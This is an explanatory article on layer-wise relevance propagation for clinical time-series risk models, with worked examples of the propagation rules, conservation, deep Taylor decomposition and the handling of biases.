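# Layer-wise relevance propagation for clinical time series: conservation of relevance and the attribution of variables over time

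## Predictions from patient records and the idea of attribution

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It passes the network's output back through the layers, dividing it at each step, until every input has a share, called its relevance. Relevance can be positive or negative. The method's defining requirement is that each step conserves the total, so the relevance of all the inputs should sum to the output. Researchers first used LRP on photographs, where the inputs are pixels. Medical researchers have since applied it to hospital records, where the inputs are heart rates, blood tests and treatments from successive hours, and where a doctor may look at the scores when deciding what to do next.

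### A patient as a table

A hospital record starts out as a long list of events, each with a time, a name and a value. To feed it to a network, researchers rearrange the list into a table with a row for each variable and a column for each hour. Four rows of such a table might look like this (the values are invented):

| Variable | 01:00 | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 88 | 95 | 104 | 118 |
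| Respiratory rate (breaths per minute) | 16 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL, a marker of kidney function) | | 1.6 | | |
| Dopamine (a drug that raises blood pressure, µg/kg/min) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Nurses and monitors record a patient's pulse at least every hour, while laboratory results may arrive once a day. Whoever prepares the data has to decide how to fill in the missing values (imputation) and how to put units such as beats per minute and milligrams per decilitre on a common scale. Both decisions affect what a variable's relevance score means.

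Real tables are much bigger. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Danish early-warning system that takes 28 laboratory values and six vital signs over 24 one-hour periods, or 816 cells per patient. Emergency physicians picked those 34 variables from a far larger record, and they kept the number small so that clinicians and engineers could discuss the explanations, even at some loss of accuracy. In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) used 398 variables for every hour of a child's stay in intensive care at a children's hospital in Los Angeles. For its 2019 sepsis challenge, the research archive PhysioNet used the same kind of table with rows and columns swapped, with one text file per patient and one row per hour.

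The model takes the table and returns a risk. In the Danish system that might be a 78% risk of acute kidney injury during the admission. The Los Angeles model re-estimates the child's risk of dying with each new hour of data.

### From the table to a risk

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function, and the result is the neuron's activation. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed and are the same for every patient.

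The last neuron produces a number called the logit, which can be any real number. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it to a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of −3 gives about 5%.

Suppose a sepsis model has just one neuron and three inputs, each in standard deviations from the average patient. The weights are 0.8 for respiratory rate, 0.5 for pulse and −0.6 for albumin, a blood protein that often falls in severe illness. The bias is −3. A patient breathes fast (2.5 above average), has a quick pulse (2 above) and low albumin (2 below). Then

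logit = −3 + (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.5 × 2) + (−0.6 × −2) = −3 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 1.2,

and the risk is 77%.

LRP can start from the logit or from the probability. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* starts from the output before it is converted to probabilities, while Yang, Tresp and colleagues, in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, start from the predicted probability. The difference is large for patients at low risk. For a patient with a 2% risk, the total relevance to distribute is 0.02 on the probability scale and about −3.9 on the logit scale. Lauritsen and colleagues, whose system outputs a percentage, point out that relevance scores are low when the predicted risk is low, because there is little relevance to distribute. Small scores may therefore reflect only a low predicted risk.

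### Three ways of reading the hours

The description above would be enough for one column of data, but a network that takes 24 or 200 columns also needs a way to combine the hours. Most use one of three designs. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveys all three.

A recurrent network processes the table one column at a time, from the earliest hour to the latest. After each column, it updates its state, a list of numbers that carries forward information from the hours so far. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) regulates this with gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. One gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another how much of the new hour to add, and a third how much of the memory to pass to the output. A creatinine result from hour 2 can affect the risk at hour 20 only through 18 further updates. The Los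 Angeles model stacks three LSTM layers.

A temporal convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, along the time axis. Each filter combines the values of a few hours, using only the current hour and earlier ones. Higher layers skip hours between the ones they combine, so a network with few layers can cover a whole day. The Danish system has three blocks of these layers, with 64 filters in each layer, and averages their output over all the hours before computing a risk.

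A transformer processes all the hours together. For each hour, it computes one attention weight for every hour in the table, with the weights summing to 1, and then takes the weighted average of the hours' internal representations. This operation does not depend on order, so the designer has to add the position or time stamp to the input. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of methods for sequence data, describes attention weights as perhaps the most widespread way of interpreting such models. They are an incomplete answer, though, because an attention weight belongs to an hour's internal representation and is never negative, so it cannot show whether a low albumin at that hour pushed the risk up or down.

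### What attribution asks

Attribution is meant to show how much each variable, at each hour, contributed to a patient's predicted risk. An attribution is a set of scores, one per input. For a patient table, the scores form a second table of the same shape, called the relevance map, with a row for each variable and a column for each hour. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat attribution as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes showing similar past cases or stating what would have changed the result.

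In the one-neuron model, respiratory rate contributed 2.0 to the logit, albumin 1.2 and pulse 1.0. Each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by its value. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues take this product as the natural explanation of a linear model. They contrast it with sensitivity, the amount by which the output moves when an input changes a little. The sensitivity to respiratory rate is 0.8 for every patient, however fast the patient is breathing, so it describes the model in general, not this patient's prediction in particular. The three contributions sum to 4.2, but the logit is 1.2 because it also includes a bias of −3, which belongs to no input. Samek and colleagues write the sum with an "approximately equal" sign for this reason.

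Deep networks have no such products to read off. An input reaches the output by many paths, and Yang and colleagues note that their number grows exponentially with the number of layers. Samek and colleagues show a harder difficulty with the function f(x, y) = x · y. If x is 2 and y is 3, the output is 6, and setting either variable to zero makes the output zero. The function does not determine how much of the 6 is due to x. A model in which high creatinine matters mainly when urine output is low has the same structure, and any method that gives each variable its own number must adopt some convention for splitting their joint effect.

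The map for one of the Danish patients adds information to the predicted risk. The system estimated a 76.2% risk of sepsis, and the largest relevance scores went to a high respiratory rate, a high pulse and low albumin. The relevance of the respiratory rate and pulse rose towards the end of the 24 hours, although the measurements themselves did not. Lauritsen and colleagues infer that the model gives more weight to recent values, which cannot be seen from the measurements alone.

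### Causes and treatments are separate questions

An attribution such as "respiratory rate: 2.0" describes the model's arithmetic. A doctor cannot learn from it what is making the patient ill or what would happen under a different treatment, because the model has learned only which records tend to go with which outcomes.

An attribution for a treatment can describe a model correctly and still be useless as advice. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, used a method other than LRP to compute attributions for an LSTM-based model of death after surgery. They warn that a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, may score highly because unstable patients receive it, and that a high score is not a reason to change the drug. Ho and colleagues give a starker example, in which a model may treat a drug as a sign of death if doctors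 use it only when withdrawing life support. A large positive score for the drug would then correctly reflect how the model uses it.

Even the sign of an attribution can mislead when a dangerous condition appears protective in patient records. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted mortality models to records of pneumonia patients and found that a history of asthma was associated with about 20% lower odds of death. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, which indicates advanced kidney failure, was also associated with better survival. The likely reason is that these patients got faster or more aggressive care, so the records mix the danger of the disease with the benefit of the treatment. An accurate model will reproduce these associations, and a faithful attribution will then show asthma lowering the predicted risk.

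*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) recounts the history of the asthma finding. A 1997 model estimated how likely pneumonia patients were to survive with the usual hospital care. Its developers wanted to know who could safely go home, and they explicitly assumed that survival at home would be similar. That assumption is badly wrong for people with asthma. In 2015 another group found the problem because they used a model they could inspect, and they corrected the asthma weight by hand. Lasko and colleagues think this missed the point, since the model had correctly estimated survival with hospital care, but its users wanted to know about survival at home. The episode supports inspecting models, but it also shows how easily people misdiagnose what they find.

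A variable can even receive a score without having any statistical link to the outcome. For example, a blood-pressure reading may depend on both the patient's condition and the height of the sensor. Sensor height by itself doesn't predict survival, but a good model will use it to correct the reading. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that several popular attribution methods systematically give such variables non-zero importance. It treats this as a serious defect, since the scores then cannot separate variables associated with the disease from those that are not. Whether it is a defect depends on how the scores are used. They correctly show someone checking the model that it uses sensor height, but they would mislead someone looking for signs of disease.

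The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* counted 64 studies of intensive-care sepsis models that reported some form of explanation. Few showed how an explanation would change what a clinician does.

### Where LRP came from

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to show which pixels of an image had counted for or against a classification. They defined the method by constraints, chiefly that total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next, but did not specify an exact formula for dividing the relevance. Formulas that give different results can therefore all count as LRP.

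Researchers soon extended LRP from images to time series. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) applied it to electrical recordings of the brain made while people imagined moving a hand or foot. Each trial was a table of 301 time points by up to 118 electrodes, and LRP gave every cell a score. The network was less accurate than the standard linear technique for eight of the ten subjects, but its relevance maps resembled known patterns of motor activity. When the network was uncertain or wrong, the relevance often lay elsewhere on the scalp, perhaps because of eye movements. At about the same time, *What is relevant in a text document?* extended LRP to documents, again with scores for and against each category.

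Yang and colleagues then applied LRP to health records. Their recurrent network predicted treatment decisions for patients with metastatic breast cancer, using 1,048 patients for training and 150 for testing. Clinical experts found that the variables with high relevance largely agreed with medical knowledge and guidelines. Lauritsen and colleagues, who used a closely related method called deep Taylor decomposition, also had doctors inspect the results. Such agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it depends on both the model and the relevance scores. The scores could look sensible because the method misdescribes a bad model, or look strange because they accurately describe a model that has learned something strange.

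LRP offers a firmer test than a doctor's approval, because one can check whether the scores add up to the prediction. But this is a weak condition. In the one-neuron example, three equal shares of 0.4 also add up to 1.2, yet they would not explain the prediction. Bach and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that introduced LRP that a decomposition satisfying their conservation equation is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. Samek and colleagues add that the field has no agreed mathematical definition of an explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

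The central question about LRP in medicine is whether a set of scores explains a patient's predicted risk because it adds up to that risk. The answer depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model actually uses, and a correct total cannot establish that by itself.

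## How relevance is passed from one layer to the one below

In the one-neuron sepsis model, each input's contribution was its value multiplied by its weight. LRP uses the same products in a deep network, one neuron at a time, from the output down to the inputs.

### Splitting and pooling

Suppose neuron j has activation aⱼ and feeds neuron k in the layer above through a connection with weight wⱼₖ. When the network makes its prediction, j adds the product zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to k's sum. On the way back, k hands j the same proportion of its own relevance, Rₖ:

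message from k to j = (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

The denominator adds up everything that feeds k, including the bias. Most neurons feed several neurons above them, so j gets several messages, and its relevance is their total:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

The process starts by setting the output neuron's relevance equal to the output. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged, but the multiplications inside recurrent networks need their own rule, which a later section covers.

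Bach and colleagues introduced the idea of messages and imposed two conditions on them. The messages a neuron sends down must add up to its relevance, and its relevance must equal the sum of the messages it receives. Together these conditions keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues also suggest that when a neuron's relevance and its sum are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should not get a smaller share than one with a smaller positive contribution. Their own formulas satisfy this constraint.

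### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented network with three inputs, each in standard deviations from the average. Heart rate is 2, lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen) is 1, and blood pressure is −1. There are two hidden neurons and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(heart rate + lactate) = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2 × lactate − blood pressure) = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3

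output = 2 × h1 − h2 = 6 − 3 = 3

LRP-0 is the proportional rule with nothing added. The output neuron has relevance 3 and a sum of 3, made up of 6 from h1 and −3 from h2. So h1 gets (6/3) × 3 = 6 and h2 gets (−3/3) × 3 = −3. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs:

| | From h1 (relevance 6) | From h2 (relevance −3) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 6 × 2/3 = 4 | | 4 |
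| Lactate | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | −3 × 2/3 = −2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | | −3 × 1/3 = −1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Lactate ends up with zero because it raises the output through h1 and lowers it by the same amount through h2.

Now suppose that only positive contributions can carry relevance. The output neuron receives only one positive contribution, the 6 from h1, so h1 gets all 3 units of relevance and h2 gets none. Heart rate and lactate share those units in the ratio 2 to 1, so heart rate scores 2, lactate scores 1 and blood pressure scores 0. These scores also add up to 3, so we can't tell from the total which set of scores is right.

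### LRP-0 is gradient times input

A network's gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input, the sensitivity described earlier. Multiplying each sensitivity by the input's value gives an older and simpler attribution method, gradient times input. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces exactly the same scores. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this equivalence to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues.

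The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. Suppose that at some layer every neuron's relevance is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it, Rₖ = aₖgₖ. This holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. If neuron k is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so the denominator in the LRP-0 formula is aₖ itself. It cancels:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) × aₖgₖ = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ

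An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on and no gradient flows through it, so it contributes to neither calculation. The remaining sum, Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ, is the gradient for j, by the chain rule. Hence Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, and the same step applies to the next layer down. The cancellation depends on including the bias in the denominator.

In the example, both hidden neurons are active, so

output = 2 × (heart rate + lactate) − (2 × lactate − blood pressure) = 2 × heart rate + blood pressure.

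The gradient is 2 for heart rate, 0 for lactate and 1 for blood pressure. Multiplying by the inputs 2, 1 and −1 gives 4, 0 and −1, as before.

This means LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as the gradient. Samek and colleagues note that in deep networks the gradient can be very noisy even where the output is accurate, a problem known as shattered gradients. The other rules are mostly attempts to make the relevance scores less noisy.

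### Four ways to change the split

In the table below, a superscript plus keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and a superscript minus does the reverse.

| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ that goes to j | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ | Follow the function as it is |
| LRP-ε (epsilon) | zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ + ε × sign of the sum) | Avoid dividing by nearly zero; mute weak neurons |
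| LRP-γ (gamma) | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) | Favour positive contributions by an adjustable amount |
| LRP-αβ (alpha-beta) | α × zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β × zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻, with α − β = 1 | Set the weight of positive and negative evidence separately |
| Positive weights (z⁺) | aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ | Pass relevance through positive weights only |

The stabiliser ε matters most when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If they contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and LRP-0 multiplies the neuron's relevance by 50 for one input and by −49 for the other. With ε = 0.3, the multipliers fall to 12.5 and −12.25. The stabiliser also loses some relevance. In the three-variable example, using the same ε at both layers gives the variables relevances of about 3.31, 0 and −0.83, which add up to 2.48 instead of 3.

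LRP-γ increases the positive weights before dividing the relevance. With γ = 1 at the output neuron, h1's contribution doubles from 6 to 12 and h2's stays at −3, so h1 gets (12/9) × 3 = 4 and h2 gets −1. Applying LRP-0 to the layer below then gives scores of 2.67 for heart rate, 0.67 for lactate and −0.33 for blood pressure. These scores lie between the two earlier results, and a larger γ would move them closer to 2, 1 and 0.

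LRP-αβ distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributors together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones together receive −1 times it. The rule works as intended only if a neuron has both kinds of contribution. In the example, h1 has no negative contributions, so it would pass on twice the relevance it received unless the programmer handled such neurons separately.

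With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out. This rule gave 2, 1 and 0 above. It matches the positive-weights rule when all activations are zero or above, which ReLU ensures inside the network but not at the inputs. For example, a scaled blood pressure of −1 with a weight of −1 makes a positive contribution, which this rule counts but the positive-weights rule ignores because the weight is negative. The first layer therefore has its own rules, which are best discussed together with how researchers scale their variables.

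### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive such rules from a standard tool of calculus. A Taylor expansion approximates a function f at a point x from its value and slopes at another point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (slope for input i at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

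If f(x̃) is zero, x̃ is a root point. The terms in the sum, called first-order terms, then add up to f(x), apart from an error due to curvature, and each can serve as the score of one input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects buildings. The root point is the input photograph with the building blurred out, so the difference between the two is just the building. For a hospital patient, the root point would be a very similar record without the signs of danger.

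Finding such a root for a whole network is slow and can fail. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found that scores based on a nearby root left a large part of the output unattributed. They therefore expanded each neuron separately, and assumed that a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant. The relevance is then linear in the neuron's inputs wherever the neuron is active, so the expansion has no curvature error, and any inputs that bring the neuron's sum to zero can serve as the root.

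There are many such inputs, and each choice produces its own rule. The output neuron in the example computes 2 × h1 − h2 at the point (3, 3). Every pair in which h2 is twice h1 is a root. The first-order terms are 2 × (3 − root value of h1) for h1 and −1 × (3 − root value of h2) for h2:

| Root (h1, h2) | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Rule at the output neuron | Heart rate, lactate, blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
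| (0, 0) | 6 and −3 | LRP-0 | 4, 0, −1 |
| (1, 2) | 4 and −1 | LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 2.67, 0.67, −0.33 |
| (1.5, 3) | 3 and 0 | Positive contributions only | 2, 1, 0 |

The last column uses LRP-0 for the layer below. LRP-0 compares the patient's hidden activations with a state in which both neurons are off. The positive-only rule compares them with a state in which h1 is halved and h2 is unchanged, so h2 cannot receive relevance. For LRP-ε, the comparison state is just short of the origin, where the neuron's sum is still slightly above zero and equals the relevance the stabiliser absorbs.

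Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, conclude that choosing a rule implicitly chooses the reference for the explanation. They add that LRP sets this reference separately for each neuron. As a result, there is generally no reference patient that a doctor could use to interpret the scores.

The theory guarantees scores that are never negative and add up exactly to the output under certain conditions, including that no bias is positive and the function never goes below zero. Montavon and colleagues were considering a network whose output measures how much of an object is present in a picture. A risk model's logit, however, is negative whenever the risk is below 50%. A positive-only rule at the output neuron would divide that negative amount among the hidden neurons that raise the risk, so evidence of danger would appear with a minus sign. LRP-0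 avoids this at the output neuron because the denominator cancels and each hidden neuron gets its own contribution.

### How much the theory justifies

Sixt and Landgraf argue that deep Taylor decomposition breaks its own assumptions. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the actual activations, a region where the slopes do not change. The method does not ensure this. They computed the roots for 1,000 inputs to a network with random weights and three layers of ten neurons each. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, when all of them should have. In 13.85% of cases the output at the root was identical to the original output, so the difference between the two points could not explain anything. An untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but the percentages may be quite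 different in a trained clinical model.

The freedom to choose roots is a deeper problem. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. If the roots move with the input, their movement affects the scores, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. They contrast this with Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that follows uniquely from four axioms, whereas no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition.

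Under the positive-weights rule, each neuron passes its relevance down in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Repeating this over many layers is like taking averages of averages, so the pattern at the bottom depends very little on where the relevance started. Sixt and two co-authors showed in 2020 that the relevance map can stay the same even when the last layer's weights are randomised or a different class is explained. A doctor using a hospital model that predicts both sepsis and kidney injury could therefore see much the same map for both.

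Arras and colleagues replied in 2022 with a test on computer-generated pictures of geometric objects, where a network answers questions such as what colour the sphere is. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 picked out the relevant objects well, and they suggested that the problem might become serious only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of questions correctly, and compared 1,000 maps. The map moved to other objects when they changed the question, but looked the same when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer instead. The scores therefore showed which object the question was about, but not why the network preferred one answer to another. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more worrying for anyone who wants to know why a model predicts a particular risk.

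Using different rules in different layers is a better defence. Sixt and Landgraf report that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used LRP-0 in the upper, fully connected layers (where every neuron feeds every neuron above) and the positive-weights rule in the convolutional layers below. The maps then changed with the class. This helps only partly, because the positive-weights rule fixes the pattern in the lower layers and the upper layers can only rescale it.

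Samek and colleagues defend the assumption of a constant factor more directly. They argue that the factor depends on a neuron's activation only through sums over many neurons, so a change in one activation barely affects it. This makes the approximation plausible for small changes but does not help when the root is far away. Developers still use the theory. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to transformers, derives its rules for attention within deep Taylor decomposition and supports them with measurements of faithfulness. It seems right to treat the theory as a source of candidate rules that must then be tested.

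### Different rules at different layers

The overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) introduced LRP-γ, and by then it had become normal to combine several rules in one network. Samek and colleagues explain the choice of rule for each part of an image classifier. Near the output, the remaining function is simple, so LRP-0 can follow it closely. LRP-ε suits the fully connected layers just below, where it removes the noise from neurons with weak or conflicting inputs. In the many convolutional layers lower down, the effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, so LRP-γ or LRP-αβ spreads relevance over a group of pixels that act together. In a medical example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combined rules in a network for tissue images, with LRP-ε (ε = 1) in the final classification layer and LRP-αβ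 in the convolutional layers.

The argument about pixels does not easily apply to patient tables. If some relevance moves from one pixel to its neighbour, the viewer still sees the same bright patch. Moving relevance from heart rate to lactate changes the explanation, as the three-variable example shows.

Higgs and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters outside image classification. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast a chaotic system of three variables, and compared the scores from several methods at 500 points. LRP-ε and LRP-γ both had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. For LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the correlation was 0.68, or 0.50 when they ignored the signs. In the maps they show, they applied this positive-only rule just at the layer before the output and used LRP-ε everywhere else. The low correlation does not make the rule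 wrong, since gradient times input is not the ground truth either, but it does show that two researchers could report rather different "LRP scores" for the same forecast.

They advise choosing a rule to suit the purpose of the explanation. Rules that favour positive contributions can distort the balance between opposing influences on a prediction, but may suit someone looking for what drives an extreme event. By that reasoning, a map meant to show why a patient's risk is moderate, with some findings raising it and others lowering it, needs a rule that keeps both positive and negative contributions.

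Tests on images favour a different setting. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) compared parameter values on 1,000 photographs and three networks. It altered pixels in order from most to least relevant and measured how quickly the networks' scores fell. Faithfulness worsened when β was too high or γ too low, so giving negative evidence nearly full weight made the maps worse. The paper also includes a version of LRP-γ that tunes its parameter automatically. These tests do not show whether the same settings would work well on laboratory values and vital signs.

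Samek and colleagues recommend searching over rules and parameters when the task has an objective measure of explanation quality. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, because this leaves no parameter to set. But when Sixt and Landgraf used this rule to explain a wrong answer, the maps stayed the same. A clinical team that adopts this default should at least compute the maps for two different outcomes and check that they differ.

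## What conservation requires and what it leaves open

Researchers speak of conservation at a single neuron, from one layer to the next, and across the whole network.

### From one neuron to the whole network

Let R(j←k) be the message from neuron k to neuron j in the layer below. The two conditions that Bach and colleagues set for messages are then Σⱼ R(j←k) = Rₖ, which is local conservation, and Rⱼ = Σₖ R(j←k). From these two equations, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derive the rest in one line, by adding up the relevance of every neuron in the lower layer:

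Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ R(j←k) = Σₖ Σⱼ R(j←k) = Σₖ Rₖ

The middle step only changes the order of addition, like totalling a table by columns instead of rows. The last step uses local conservation. Neighbouring layers therefore have the same total relevance, which is layer-wise conservation. At the top of the network that total is the output f(x), so repeating the argument layer by layer down to the inputs gives global conservation, Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x). Arras and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out.

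A correct total at the inputs does not show that relevance was conserved at every layer, since one layer may have doubled it and the next halved it. One can also rescale any set of scores to match the output, as long as they don't add up to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes LRP's requirement of conservation at every layer as particularly strong. The requirement also helps locate faults, because one can compare the relevance entering and leaving each component and see where the totals differ. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) applies it to single operations, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and gives rules for 47 of them.

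### The difference from a reference patient

Other attribution methods also have scores that must add up, but to a different number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which compares the patient's input with a reference input. The method averages each variable's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the patient, then multiplies that average by the change in the variable. Adding up the gradient's contributions along a path gives the total change in the function, so the scores sum to f(patient) − f(reference), a property called completeness.

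Shapley values have a property similar to conservation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) expresses a prediction as a base value plus one score per variable. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that the base value is the expected prediction when none of the patient's values is known. The scores therefore add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the base value.

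LRP and integrated gradients preserve the same total only if the prediction for the reference is zero. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the methods differ in how they distribute the total, not in what they preserve, holds only in that case. In the one-neuron sepsis model, the average patient has a logit of −3, or a 4.7% risk. With that patient as the reference, integrated gradients gives each input its weight times its value, as before. These scores add up to 4.2, the difference between the prediction's logit of 1.2 and the reference's −3. LRP has to account for the logit of 1.2 itself, so it must also assign the remaining −3 somewhere.

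Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose prediction is close to zero, so that users can ignore the reference when they interpret the attributions. For object recognition, a black image works. For a hospital model, whether a prediction is close to zero depends on the scale, since a probability of 4.7% is nearly zero but the same prediction expressed as a logit is −3.

A logit of zero means a 50% risk. Bach and colleagues chose this zero point to measure contributions from the state of greatest uncertainty. But for a rare outcome, a 50% risk is alarmingly high. Suppose 4% of patients develop sepsis and the model gives one patient a 20% risk. That is five times the usual risk, yet the logit is −1.4, so the relevances in a map that conserves it add up to a negative number. Measured from the logit for 4%, which is −3.2, the total is +1.8. Both totals are correct, but the second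 is much closer to what a doctor would want to know.

### Who receives the bias

The −3.2 is the log-odds of a probability of 0.04, ln(0.04/0.96). If zero stands for the average value of each input and the inputs have modest effects, the output bias will be close to this number after training. For many patients this bias, which does not depend on their measurements, will be the largest term in the logit.

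LRP can leave the bias's share of the relevance with the bias. Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, which receives relevance like any other neuron but has no inputs to pass it to. According to Bach and colleagues, if a neuron has relevance R, bias b and total sum z, its other inputs together receive R × (1 − b/z). A negative bias can therefore give these inputs more relevance than the neuron had. In the sepsis model, where b = −3 and both R and z are 1.2, they receive 1.2 × (1 + 3/1.2) = 4.2, which is 3.5 times the output.

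The relevance of the inputs alone adds up to the output only if the bias's share is distributed among them. In one of their formulas, Bach and colleagues divide the bias equally among the inputs. Another way is to omit the bias from the denominator, so that the inputs share the output in proportion to their contributions.

| | Bias kept separate | Bias split equally | Output shared in proportion |
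|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| Albumin | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| Pulse | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| Bias | −3.0 | | |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The equal split gives the pulse a score of zero, although it is two standard deviations above average and raised the logit by 1.0. It also makes the scores depend on the size of the table. In a table of 816 cells like the Danish one, each cell would get about −0.004 from a bias of −3.2. That is too small to notice on a coloured map, but it adds up to −0.09 for each variable over 24 hours. With two-hour periods instead, each cell would get twice as much.

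Sharing the bias in proportion looks better here, but it gives a badly misleading score for a patient at low risk. Suppose a patient is average in every way except for a respiratory rate one standard deviation above the mean. This contributes 0.8, so the logit is −2.2 and the risk is 10%, about twice the average. Respiratory rate is the only input with a contribution, so it receives the entire −2.2, and the map would show fast breathing as strongly protective. The equal split also gives it a negative score, −0.2. Keeping the bias separate gives 0.8, which has the right sign and size.

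A deep network has a bias in every neuron, and these do not reduce to one constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

f(x) = Σ (input × its gradient) + Σ (bias × its gradient)

LRP-0 assigns the first sum to the inputs and leaves the second with the biases. In the one-neuron model, the second sum is −3 for every patient. In a deep network it varies between patients, because a hidden neuron's bias affects the output only when the neuron is active. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a result on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A model that used only the bias part of its output classified more than 30% of the test images correctly, when guessing would get about 1%. The bias part therefore contains considerable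 information about the input, even though LRP assigns none of it to the inputs.

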